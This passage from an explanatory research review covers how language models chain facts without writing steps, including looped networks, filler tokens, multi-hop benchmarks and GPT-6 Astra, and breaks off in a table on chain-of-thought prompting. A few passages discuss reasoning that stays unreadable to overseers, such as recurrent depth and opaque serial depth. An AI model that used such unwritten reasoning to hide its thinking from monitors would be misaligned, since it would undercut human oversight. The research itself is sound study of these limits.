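The network never learned to combine the 2,000 facts it had seen only on their own, even after 2 million training steps. Wang and colleagues traced this to the lack of a second copy of those facts in the upper layers. The upper layers store a fact only if training has used it as a second hop, because otherwise storing it there doesn't reduce the training loss. Suppose a network has seen "Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula" only as a single fact. Its lower layers can find Lula when the prompt names Wonder. If the prompt instead describes him as the singer of "Superstition",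 the network identifies him around the middle layers, but the layers above have no record of his mother.

Wang and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to compare two entities, for example by age. This task requires two facts, but the network can look them up in parallel, both in the lower layers. After long training, it succeeded even with facts that had never appeared in a comparison. The network therefore seems to fail on two-hop questions because it must look up one fact after the other, not simply because it has seen the facts only on their own.

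### The second fact decides

In the failed test, neither fact had ever appeared in a combination during training, so the result couldn't show which one caused the failure. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested the two facts separately by sorting test questions into four groups, based on how each fact had appeared in training. The letter I marks a fact that training also used in two-hop questions, and O marks a fact that appeared only on its own. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used the same groups in August 2026, with 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop training questions. The table gives that study's results for an ordinary eight-layer network and a modified "looped" network, explained below.

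| Test group | First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | used in combinations | used in combinations | reaches 100% after long training | 100% |
| OI | seen only singly | used in combinations | improves later in training | 97% |
| IO | used in combinations | seen only singly | stays near chance | 97% |
| OO | seen only singly | seen only singly | stays near chance | 84% |

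If the ordinary network had only seen a fact in isolation, it could use that fact for the first hop but not for the second.

Ye and colleagues tested this more directly by removing selected facts from the second position in all training questions while keeping them in the first. Their network then failed on questions that needed those facts as second hops, but it did no worse on other questions. The more often training used a fact as a second hop, the earlier the network learned to use it that way. In another run, the training data contained only two-hop questions and no single facts, and the network still learned to answer new combinations, though it took longer. For this network, practice at combining facts mattered more than seeing each fact on its own.

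Even when the network fails, its hidden states often contain the bridge entity. Ye and colleagues tested for it by inserting a hidden state into a run on another question and decoding the result. At a stage of training when the network could not yet answer OI questions, this method recovered the right bridge entity in 98.6% of cases, compared with 99.9% for II questions, which the network could answer. Researchers can evidently decode an entity from a hidden state before the network's upper layers can use it.

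According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, when a network trains on a single fact, its upper layers only have to turn the answer into an output. For "Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula", the lower layers get from the name and the relation to Lula, and the answer is already present from layer 5 on. In a two-hop question, the upper layers would have to take a hidden state that represents Stevie Wonder and look up his mother from it, which training on single facts never requires.

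To test the account, the researchers tried to predict the final hidden state from the state at layer 5 with a single matrix multiplication. The prediction was nearly perfect for single facts and clearly worse for two-hop questions. This shows that the upper layers do little computation on single facts, but not that they couldn't do more.

In a further, more convincing experiment, the researchers continued training only layer 5 and above of a trained network on the O facts, presenting each fact as a pair of hidden states instead of words. This training included no two-hop questions, yet accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially. Accuracy may have risen because the upper layers now stored these facts, as Wang and colleagues would expect, or because they had learned to look up facts from a hidden state. Both explanations imply that a network can use a fact for the second hop only if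 its upper layers have been trained to retrieve that fact from an entity the network inferred.

### Running the same layers twice

If the lower layers already hold every individual fact, a network could avoid the problem by using those layers again for the second hop. A looped network does this by feeding the output of its block of layers back in as input for another pass with the same weights. Back-patching, described in the previous section, does something similar by hand to an already trained model, whereas a looped network repeats its layers throughout training and can adapt to the repetition.

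Wang and colleagues tried this by giving the last four layers of their network the same weights as the first four. The network then learned to combine the facts it had seen only on their own, though much more slowly than it learned to combine the other facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used the same arrangement for the network in the last column of the table. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the looped network scored 79% on IO questions and 66% on OO questions, compared with 74% and 62% for a version built like Llama.

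The researchers also checked why looping works. They compared the hidden state for the bridge entity at layer 5, where the second pass begins, with the state the same entity produces at layer 1 when the prompt names it. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.81 in the looped network and almost exactly 0 in the ordinary one. The looped network processes names and intermediate results with the same weights, so it learns to represent both in nearly the same form. It can then use what it has stored about a named entity when it has identified that entity itself.

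*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) ran a four-layer block repeatedly with shared weights and found that a fixed number of passes was enough for two-hop questions about facts not combined in training. It adjusted the number of passes to the question only for longer chains, where this helped.

Looping doesn't always work well, though. In *DiscoLoop*, half of the 10,000 training facts never appeared in a combination, compared with 5% in the other experiments. The entities formed two groups with no facts connecting them, and all the two-hop training questions were about one group. A plain looped network learned to answer some two-hop questions about the other group, but its accuracy stayed far from perfect.

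Facts added after training are even harder to combine. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a looped network until it could combine facts it had seen only separately, then fine-tuned it on 2,000 new single facts. The network could immediately use a new fact for the first hop. When it needed a new fact for the second hop, it found the right bridge entity in its middle layers but still gave a wrong answer. Fixing this required another very long round of training or many more training examples that combined the new facts.

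He and colleagues also found that a network can answer new combinations accurately without being able to combine facts it learns later. In one run, they added training questions that used the O facts only as second hops. The network's accuracy on unseen questions jumped late in training, as in grokking, but the bridge entity never appeared in its middle layers. When they later taught this network new facts, it memorised them but couldn't combine them with old ones. When the added questions used the O facts in both positions, the network did represent the bridge entity, and it reached the same result as the slowly trained network in about 300,000 steps instead of about a million. A network can thus skip most of the long training if it sees enough combinations and they include each fact in each position.

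The larger networks that Wang and colleagues tried learned faster but showed the same pattern. However, these experiments use random facts in which each entity is a single symbol, so they can't show how a model behaves after training on a large part of the internet.

### Teaching invented facts to large models

Balesni and colleagues tried to close this gap by teaching large models the invented marriages and birthplaces mentioned earlier, in ordinary English. They made up 693 chains. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing. For 450 chains, the training data contained both single facts and the two-hop question, with and without written steps. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, and the two-hop questions were the test. With 30 wordings of each question, this made 68,580 training examples.

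Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and answered most of the new two-hop questions well when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, all four were at chance. For the two open models, whose answer probabilities could be measured, the right answer was no more probable than answers shuffled at random. Missing knowledge can't explain the failure, and the models' success with written steps shows that they understood the questions.

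Balesni and colleagues used this result to test whether the failures come from facts being stored in the wrong order of layers. A two-hop lookup needs the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. If training spread facts evenly across the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order. A model with no other problem would then answer about 50% of two-hop questions correctly, and more if it stored some facts in several places. The models scored close to zero, so storage order cannot be the only problem. Likewise, if models identify the bridge entity too late, that can explain why many questions fail but not why nearly all of them do.

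The researchers then tried two ways of forcing the models to combine the facts. In the first, they trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 on the first-hop facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second-hop facts, then trained all layers on the two-hop questions. This put the facts in the right order, but the model still failed to combine them.

The other attempt added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10, at the end of its description in the question. The model learned to do this for the chains in the training data but didn't represent the right spouse on the test questions, so this attempt doesn't show what would have happened if it had.

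The failure looks less surprising given the results on the four test groups. The 243 test chains use facts that the model had never used in any combination, which makes them OO questions, and an ordinary network fails on those even after millions of training steps. The layer-by-layer training also doesn't address the cause of failure that the experiments on small networks suggest. Layers 12 to 24 learned Hay's birthplace only from sentences that name Hay, not from a hidden state that the model had produced by working out who Russ is married to.

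Balesni and colleagues suggest much the same cause. In training, the model writes "Hay" when completing one fact and reads "Hay" when completing another. The internal state that makes it write "Hay" may not let it look up where Hay was born.

The fine-tuning also put little pressure on the models to learn a general method. Each chain in the training data combined two single facts into one two-hop fact, which gives 0.5 two-hop facts per single fact, whereas the network that grokked had 7.2 two-hop questions per single fact. The models also went through the data only once. Balesni and colleagues mention the low ratio as a limitation. Their experiment is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on separate facts doesn't let a model combine them, but it doesn't rule out that other training would.

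### When one fact is already familiar

The same researchers got a different result when only the first fact was invented. They taught Llama 3 8B details about fictional people, such as their favourite programming languages and countries of birth, using 17 sets of about 20 facts each. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that also required a real fact from pretraining, such as the year her favourite language was released.

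The model correctly answered over 99% of the questions about the invented facts, about 65% of those about the real facts, and about 20% of the two-hop questions without written steps. If it could answer a two-hop question only when it knew the real fact, it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs it knew (20/65). Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was invented for this experiment, so the model can't have memorised a link between her and Scala's release year. The researchers also compared the results with shuffled answers to account for guessing common ones. For these reasons, the 20% is some of the best evidence that an ordinary large model can combine two stored facts.

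Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one of them comes from pretraining. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the invented fact always supplied the first hop and the real fact the second. These are OI questions, which small networks also learn to answer. When He and colleagues added new facts to their looped network, they saw the same asymmetry. None of these studies tested a large model on the reverse case, with a real first fact and an invented second one, and results from the small networks suggest that it would mostly fail.

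The benefit of putting both invented facts in one training document was fragile. With facts about ten other couples between the two relevant ones, accuracy dropped to chance, although the model still gave the right answers more probability than random ones. Llama 3 8B scored above zero without fine-tuning when the researchers put both facts in the prompt among facts about ten other chains. The model can use facts in the prompt through attention, so it doesn't need to retrieve them from its weights.

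### Combined facts in pretraining

Fine-tuning adds facts late in training, so it doesn't show whether a model could combine invented facts it had been trained on from the start. Karmim and colleagues included 100,000 invented people in the pretraining text. Each had six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, as well as a friend and an enemy. When the text contained only single facts, a small GPT-2 correctly answered 97% of the one-hop questions and about 1% of the two-hop questions about people in the group with no combined facts. Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 774 million parameters, did no better on two-hop questions.

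The researchers then compared nine formats for the text they added about one group of people. Texts that always named the friend left two-hop accuracy at 2%. Texts that combined facts without naming the friend raised it to 54% in ordinary sentences and 71% in a bare notation of linked names and relations. A mixture of all these forms gave the highest score, the 76% reported earlier. For people who had never appeared in a combination, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% in every format. A network built like Llama showed the same pattern, and no format produced correct answers to three-hop questions.

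The 76% is weaker evidence that the model combined facts than the comparison suggests. The fine-tuning data did not include the test questions, but the pretraining text had contained combined facts about the same people. A sentence giving the birthday of a person's friend links that person directly to the date, so a model could answer by recalling the sentence. This would also explain why leaving the friend unnamed worked so much better than naming him.

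The low scores for everyone else are easier to interpret. Those people's friends had never appeared in a combination either, so these were again OO questions, but in ordinary English and about facts the model had learned in pretraining. Learning invented facts late, during fine-tuning, therefore can't be the only reason models fail to combine them.

### More hops need many more examples

The number of multi-hop training questions a network needs depends on the length of the chain of facts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on facts about 500 invented entities and 20 relations. It always included every individual fact in the training data and increased the number of multi-hop questions until the network could answer new ones. The table gives the smallest number tried that worked.

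| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100% |

With half as many questions, the network scored only 4.9% on three hops (100,000 questions) and 6.3% on four (a million). Going from two hops to four therefore took up to 100 times as much data, and 20 times as much in a smaller world of 250 entities and 10 relations. The researchers describe the growth as exponential in the number of hops. That is hard to establish from three chain lengths, and they didn't look for the smallest number of questions that works for two hops, but the amount of data needed rose steeply in both worlds.

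They also found a likely reason. A chain of k hops can follow 20^k sequences of relations, which is 400 for two hops and 160,000 for four. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, leaving 400 sequences, the network learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. The number of training examples needed depended mainly on the number of possible sequences, and much less on the number of facts to combine.

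Training on shorter chains before longer ones, called curriculum learning, considerably reduced the amount of data needed, but that amount still grew with the length of the chain. The number of layers the network needs also grows, in proportion to the number of hops, and the researchers give a mathematical argument for this.

These networks were trained only on facts and questions about them. In ordinary text, long chains that omit the intermediate entities are presumably much rarer than short ones, yet a network seems to need many more examples of long chains than of short ones. This is a plausible reason why latent reasoning drops sharply on longer chains, but nobody has measured how often such chains occur in a pretraining corpus.

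### Two hops within the prompt

A simpler test of realistic models shows that stored facts are only part of the problem. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of web text. He then gave each model seven short sentences. The first three state the birth years of three people. The next three each say that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, for example that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The last is an unfinished sentence about Bob's birth year, which the model must complete immediately.

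The prompt contains everything the model needs, and the models were 99% to 100% accurate when a similar prompt stated the requested year directly. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers, the architecture that GPT and Llama models use, did noticeably better. They scored about 50%, as a model would if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest. All the others scored within five percentage points of guessing, and the larger Transformers lost most of their advantage when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt.

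The models didn't have to retrieve these facts from their weights, so storage order or a missing second copy can't explain the scores. General web text seems to give a model little practice even at using one result to find another within a prompt. In Allen-Zhu's runs, 8-billion-parameter models barely learned this skill from a trillion tokens of filtered web text, though he expects that larger models trained on more data may well learn it. He recommends mixing simple two-hop examples into the data early in pretraining, because he finds basic skills hard to add afterward.

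The result seems to conflict with Llama 3 8B's success on two-hop questions with both facts in the prompt. But Llama 3 8B was trained on far more text. According to Allen-Zhu, the closely related Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 times as many tokens as his own 8B models. Llama 3 8B had also gone through instruction training, and the questions were different, so the two experiments don't isolate the effect of any one difference.

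### Why large pretrained models sometimes succeed

Small networks fail on a type of question that large pretrained models sometimes answer, and so do models tested on newly added facts. The simplest explanation that fits these experiments is that a model needs practice using a fact as a second hop, and that pretraining provides this practice for some facts but not others. Texts often mention the creator of Scala or the capital of a country just after referring to the language or country indirectly, but they never mention Hay's birthplace in this way.

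The same explanation fits the gap on SOCRATES between questions whose facts are linked by a country and those linked by a year, since writers seldom use a birth year to get from one fact to another. It also allows for an effect of model size, because more training text contains more combinations and a larger model can store more facts twice. Newer frontier models do answer more two-hop questions without written steps.

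Other factors probably contribute. Some of the success of large models comes from memorised links between the head and answer entities, which the experiments with invented facts rule out by design. Fine-tuned models may fail partly because they trained only briefly. The need to practise each second fact has been shown only in small networks of about eight layers, trained on random facts. A large model might learn a more general method from the many combinations of facts in ordinary text, so that it could use a fact as a second hop without having practised it in that role. Karmim and colleagues saw no sign of this in models of up to 774 million parameters, about a tenth of the size of Llama 3 8B.

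Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by teaching a large model a new fact about a famous person, such as an invented hobby of Stevie Wonder's, and then asking for the hobby of the singer of "Superstition". The model would have had plenty of practice identifying him but none using the new fact as a second hop. If it answers correctly without writing out steps, it has learned something more general than the small networks did. If it fails, this would help explain why editing a fact stored in a model often doesn't change the model's answers to questions that build on that fact, since the model has had no practice using the edited fact as a second hop either.

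## How many steps models can take without writing them down

Large models have become much better at two-hop questions since 2024, so researchers can now study how many facts a model can chain together when it must answer immediately. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this around the turn of 2026 with questions of two, three and four hops. One was the earlier question about the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death.

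### Chains that run through numbers

Each question starts from a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. A template then maps that number to something else, such as the element with that atomic number, the US state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of a prize in the year 1900 plus the number. Other templates map a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or a prizewinner to the year or day of the month they were born.

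| Hops | Question | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Who won the chemistry Nobel for the year 1900 plus technetium's atomic number? | technetium → 43 → George de Hevesy |
| 3 | Which flower represents the state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death? | Pushkin → 37 → Nebraska → goldenrod |
| 4 | Take Che Guevara's age at death and find the best actress at the Academy Awards with that number. Which state's place in the order of joining equals her day of birth? | Guevara → 39 → Elizabeth Taylor → 27 → Florida |

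Earlier datasets allowed shortcuts, and Balesni and colleagues had found that invented facts posed a special difficulty. Greenblatt therefore used real facts but combined them in ways that hardly anyone would write about. He also chose templates with enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%, and he applied the same rule to the intermediate results.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge explains very few of its errors. The table shows how two models scored without written steps, including their scores when filler tokens (here, the numbers from 1 to 300) followed the question.

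| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |

GPT-4 (2023) scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three, little better than guessing. Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer models weren't always better. On four hops, every model was at or near chance.

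Accuracy drops more at four hops than it would if the error rate per step stayed constant. If Gemini 3 Pro with filler succeeded 60% of the time at each step that uses one result to find the next, it would get 36% on three hops (0.6²), close to the measured 34%, and about 22% on four (0.6³). Its actual four-hop score is near chance, which suggests that the model runs out of something it needs, perhaps layers for another lookup. The comparison is rough because the four-hop questions also use harder facts, such as the exact birthday of a particular Oscar winner.

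A good part of the difficulty is recalling the facts. Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, listing for example every possible year and its physics laureate, so that the model only had to match entries. When he repeated the question and the tables in the prompt, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Opus 4.5 can evidently follow four steps without writing them down if it doesn't have to retrieve the facts from its weights.

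### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens carry no information about the problem, because the same sequence follows every question. They only give the model more positions to compute in before it has to answer. Problem repeats, where the prompt states the whole question several times, can have a similar effect.

For years, the evidence suggested that ordinary models couldn't benefit from filler text, such as dots, in place of written reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that a 2023 study led by Tamera Lanham replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots and found no benefit. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that small networks could learn to use filler, but only after special training on problems whose steps could run in parallel.

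Greenblatt (2025) reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that later models gain from filler without any such training. On 907 fairly easy competition maths problems, Opus 4.5 got 45% right when it had to answer immediately, and 51% with either filler or five copies of the problem. Counting, dots and 300 words of lorem ipsum worked about equally well as filler. On generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, ten copies of the problem raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 60%. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, released by Anthropic in March 2024, so the ability existed well over a year before Greenblatt's post.

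Repeats helped more reliably than filler, particularly for weaker models. GPT-5.2 improved from 25% to 33% on the arithmetic problems with repeats but hardly at all with filler. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 53% to 68% with repeats and fell to 32% with filler, although filler helped it a great deal on the multi-hop questions. Very long filler often lowered scores.

### Why extra positions might help

Adding filler tokens to a prompt doesn't give the model more layers. Information at one position can reach a later position only in a higher layer, so a chain of dependent steps still has to fit between the first layer and the last. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure based on this kind of limit as a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without writing it down.

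Extra positions allow more work within the same layers. A model could look up several facts at once, keep one result at one position while it computes at another, or try the same lookup more than once. Repeating the question may also help because each word can attend only to itself and earlier words, so every word in the second copy can draw on the complete question, unlike most words in the first.

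Brauer and colleagues examined what happens at the filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. When the task was to add a given number to Mozart's age at death, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. The table gives the results for three other tasks.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
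| Add two recalled numbers | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Name a letter in a word the model must recall, such as the last letter of a state's capital | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations given in the prompt | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

Filler before the question gave no gain. This is expected if the model uses the extra positions to process the question, because positions before the question have no access to it.

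The researchers then applied the logit lens to the filler positions. When the model had to add two recalled numbers, the first was most readable in the early filler positions and the second in later ones. When it answered correctly, the sum then appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing. DeepSeek had recalled the facts but failed to combine them, the same failure that the compositionality gap measures.

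To check whether the model uses this information, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of addition questions that differed only in the recalled fact. Each position stores vectors for later positions to attend to, and they copied those at the filler positions from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions in the second run, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. When the model had to recall two numbers, copying the vectors from only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the effect of copying them from all the filler positions.

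In the chain of equations without filler, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to make calculations that already fit into one pass more reliable, but not to allow longer ones. This would explain why filler nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score while four-hop questions stayed out of reach.

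Other experiments don't fit this account so well. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic, multiplication and counting variables in code. Filler helped many of them, by up to 13 percentage points, but the best kind of filler differed between models and tasks. In one multiplication test, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B still gained when the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them. Those positions couldn't have computed anything about the question, so the gain must have had another cause, such as a change in how the model distributes its attention. In another test, filler lists of animals or fruit made a newer Qwen model abandon the short answer format, and its multiplication accuracy fell from about 90% to almost zero.

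So filler can also act as a cue that changes how a model responds. Brauer and colleagues have stronger evidence for recalled facts, because they could read the facts at the filler positions and change the answer by swapping them. Nobody outside Google can run that test on Gemini 3 Pro, because its weights aren't public.

### Chains compared with sums

If the number of layers limits how long a chain of facts a model can follow, the model should be better at recalling the same number of facts independently and adding them up. Greenblatt tested this with questions such as the sum of Rosalind Franklin's age at death and the number of crusades.

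Models did better at adding N recalled numbers than at following N hops, though Greenblatt had expected a larger difference. With six numbers to add, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the right total 75% of the time, even though the typical total was nearly 300. A model can therefore often approximate a sum that it can't compute exactly. Following hops doesn't allow approximate answers, since the element next to the right one in the periodic table is still wrong.

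Greenblatt also compared asking for the sum of two recalled numbers with asking for the name of the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which adds one step that depends on the sum.

| Model | Sum of two facts | Element with that atomic number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 89.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with five repeats | 85.7% | 7.3% |

Naming an element from its atomic number is easy for these models when the question gives the number. The difficulty comes from having to do it with a number that the model has only just computed. (The two sets of questions aren't quite identical, since Greenblatt left atomic numbers out of the sums in the harder set.)

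### Leo Gao's prediction

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps. He turned the prediction into two questions on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. The easier one, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, asks whether a model will be able by 2026 to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death. The harder one asks for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

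The rules for the easier question forbid written steps, fine-tuning on such questions and examples of similar ones in the prompt. They also require the right answer at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token. Opus 4.5 gave the right sum in all 128 attempts without examples or repeats of the question in the prompt. Greenblatt ran these at temperature 1, which adds randomness, so the model would almost certainly pass at temperature 0 too.

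The result on the harder question is less clear. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never got it right in 128 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, but Greenblatt had put 20 examples in the prompt to stop it from reasoning first. He later found a prompt that worked without them for this one question. At temperature 0 the model still reasoned, which invalidated the test, so he used 0.3 and discarded the attempts in which it reasoned.

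Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both questions should resolve to yes. The evidence is solid for the easier question, but that question adds two independent facts and doesn't require a chain. The harder question does contain a chain, but the evidence for it comes from one model with an awkward prompt.

### How far to trust the scores

The most serious doubt about the Gemini results is whether the model answered without written steps. Google doesn't let users switch off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro. Greenblatt sent his questions through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, wrote the start of the model's answer himself, and marked a response wrong if any reasoning came back. The model could still have reasoned without OpenRouter returning the text. He puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a bit below 10%.

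The results support Greenblatt, because a model that wrote out its steps in hidden text should do well on four-hop questions, and Gemini didn't. He also capped the output at 20 tokens, which would leave little room for reasoning, and removing the cap didn't change the scores much. Hidden reasoning isn't a concern with the Claude models, but their scores are much lower, so the claim that a model from 2025 could answer a third of three-hop questions depends on Gemini alone.

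A second limitation is that the questions come from a small set of templates, nearly all of which pass through a number, so the scores are weak evidence about chains through people, cities or companies. The results also depend on which facts are tested. In the test with better-known facts, which left out the questions about prizewinners, Opus 4 improved and Gemini did slightly worse. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to Gemini knowing prizewinners unusually well. If so, part of Gemini's lead over Opus 4 comes from how well it knows certain facts, and the lead would shrink on other topics.

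Older models did badly on both SOCRATES and Greenblatt's questions. On SOCRATES, the best models of 2024 combined facts linked by a year only about 5% of the time. GPT-4 scored 9.7% on Greenblatt's questions, which also depend on numbers, including years. Newer models reached 46% on the same questions without filler.

Greenblatt also counted every question, whereas SOCRATES filters questions for each model. He put worked examples in the prompt, and SOCRATES's low scores come from prompts without them. Gemini's 60% includes 14 points from filler, so 46% is the fairer figure to compare with the 2024 results.

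The improvement also bears on whether models need practice with each fact as a second hop. Hardly any text identifies a chemistry laureate through an atomic number, so Gemini can't have learned these particular combinations. It may still have practiced recalling laureates from an implied year, for instance from texts that mention who won "the following year", so the results are compatible with a general skill but don't prove one.

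### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (2026) can follow longer chains. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra never did worse than Sol. He estimates that Astra manages about four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two to three for Sol.

One group of prompts shows the effect of length especially well. In the shortest, the model has to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Each longer version replaces the starting point with a description. Belgrade becomes the last capital that the Danube passes, then the Danube becomes the longest river through Ulm, and then Ulm becomes Einstein's birthplace.

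| The chain starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein | 20% | 0% |

The last drop probably comes from the length of the chain, since Einstein's birthplace is well known. The step from the Danube to Ulm lowered Astra's accuracy only a little, perhaps because people mention the city and the river together so often that the step takes almost no extra work. Subramani made up the questions himself, ran each prompt only 20 to 50 times, and calls the study unsystematic. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any attempt.

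*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports a similar result from a larger test. Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions in a task called n-hop lookup, with chains of up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%. Judging by its name, the task probably supplies the facts, as Greenblatt's tables did, which would explain why Astra can handle ten hops there but struggles with about half as many in Subramani's questions. Filler still helped Astra on competition maths, where counting to 500 raised its score from 77% to about 89%.

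Astra may owe some of this to its architecture. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, covers reports that it uses "recurrent depth", another name for the looping described in the previous section. Some safety researchers fear that this design would let more of a model's reasoning happen where nobody can read it. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the design. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, thinks it highly likely, and quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

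Subramani suggests that looping could help even without much extra depth. A second pass through the early layers gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored there, and the model carries over a whole hidden state between passes, which can hold far more than a single written token. This fits the results on small looped networks. But Astra and Sol were also trained differently, and Raschka attributes most of Astra's success to its training. Gemini 3 Pro also improved on GPT-4, though there are no reports that it uses looping.

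## Chain-of-thought: the method and its measured gains

Even GPT-6 Astra answered the longest version of Subramani's Belgrade question correctly only 20% of the time when it had to respond immediately. Writing down intermediate results first often removes this difficulty, and on SOCRATES it raised GPT-4o's score from 7.6% to 92.8%. But Yang and colleagues chose the SOCRATES questions so that a model has to go through the middle step, and written steps add little on many other tasks.

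### What counts as chain-of-thought

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced the term for a series of intermediate steps, written in ordinary language, that leads to the final answer. If x is the question, c the written steps and y the answer, the two ways of answering are:

direct answer: y ~ p(y | x)

chain-of-thought: c ~ p(c | x), then y ~ p(y | x, c)

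The sign ~ means the model samples the text on the left from the probabilities on the right. With chain-of-thought, the answer depends on the steps as well as the question. An explanation written after the answer isn't chain-of-thought, because it can't affect the answer.

The table shows three ways of answering the "Superstition" question and a word problem from Wei and colleagues' paper. In the word problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.

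| | Who is the mother of the singer of "Superstition"? | How many apples does the cafeteria have? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Lula, if the model combines the facts internally | 27 (wrong) |
| Chain-of-thought | Stevie Wonder sings "Superstition". His mother is Lula. So the answer is Lula. | Lunch leaves 23 − 20 = 3 apples. Buying 6 makes 3 + 6 = 9. So the answer is 9. |
| Self-ask | Follow-up question: who sings "Superstition"? Stevie Wonder. Follow-up question: who is Stevie Wonder's mother? Lula. Final answer: Lula. | Follow-up question: how many apples are left after lunch? 3. Follow-up question: how many are there after buying 6 more? 9. Final answer: 9. |

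Ofir Press and colleagues introduced self-ask in the 2022 paper that defined the compositionality gap. Worked examples in the prompt show the model how to pose a sub-question, answer it and go on to the next one. For the apples problem, this is just a wordier chain-of-thought. It is more useful for a chain of facts, because software can send each sub-question to a search engine and insert the result when the model may not know the fact.

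Before the term "chain-of-thought" existed, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before giving the result of a long addition or a computer program. Putting examples in the prompt also worked, though less well than training. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a scratchpad, where later steps store and reuse results, from a chain-of-thought, which only lists values in sequence. The distinction is slight, since a model can look back at any number it has written, whatever the format.

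### Worked examples in the prompt

Wei and colleagues started from an existing technique in which the prompt contains a few example questions with answers, and the model continues the pattern with a new question. They added written steps to each example answer and did not change the models' weights. They wrote eight examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five sets of maths word problems. The hardest set was GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that take several steps. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems that each model solved.

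| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with written steps |
|---|---|---|
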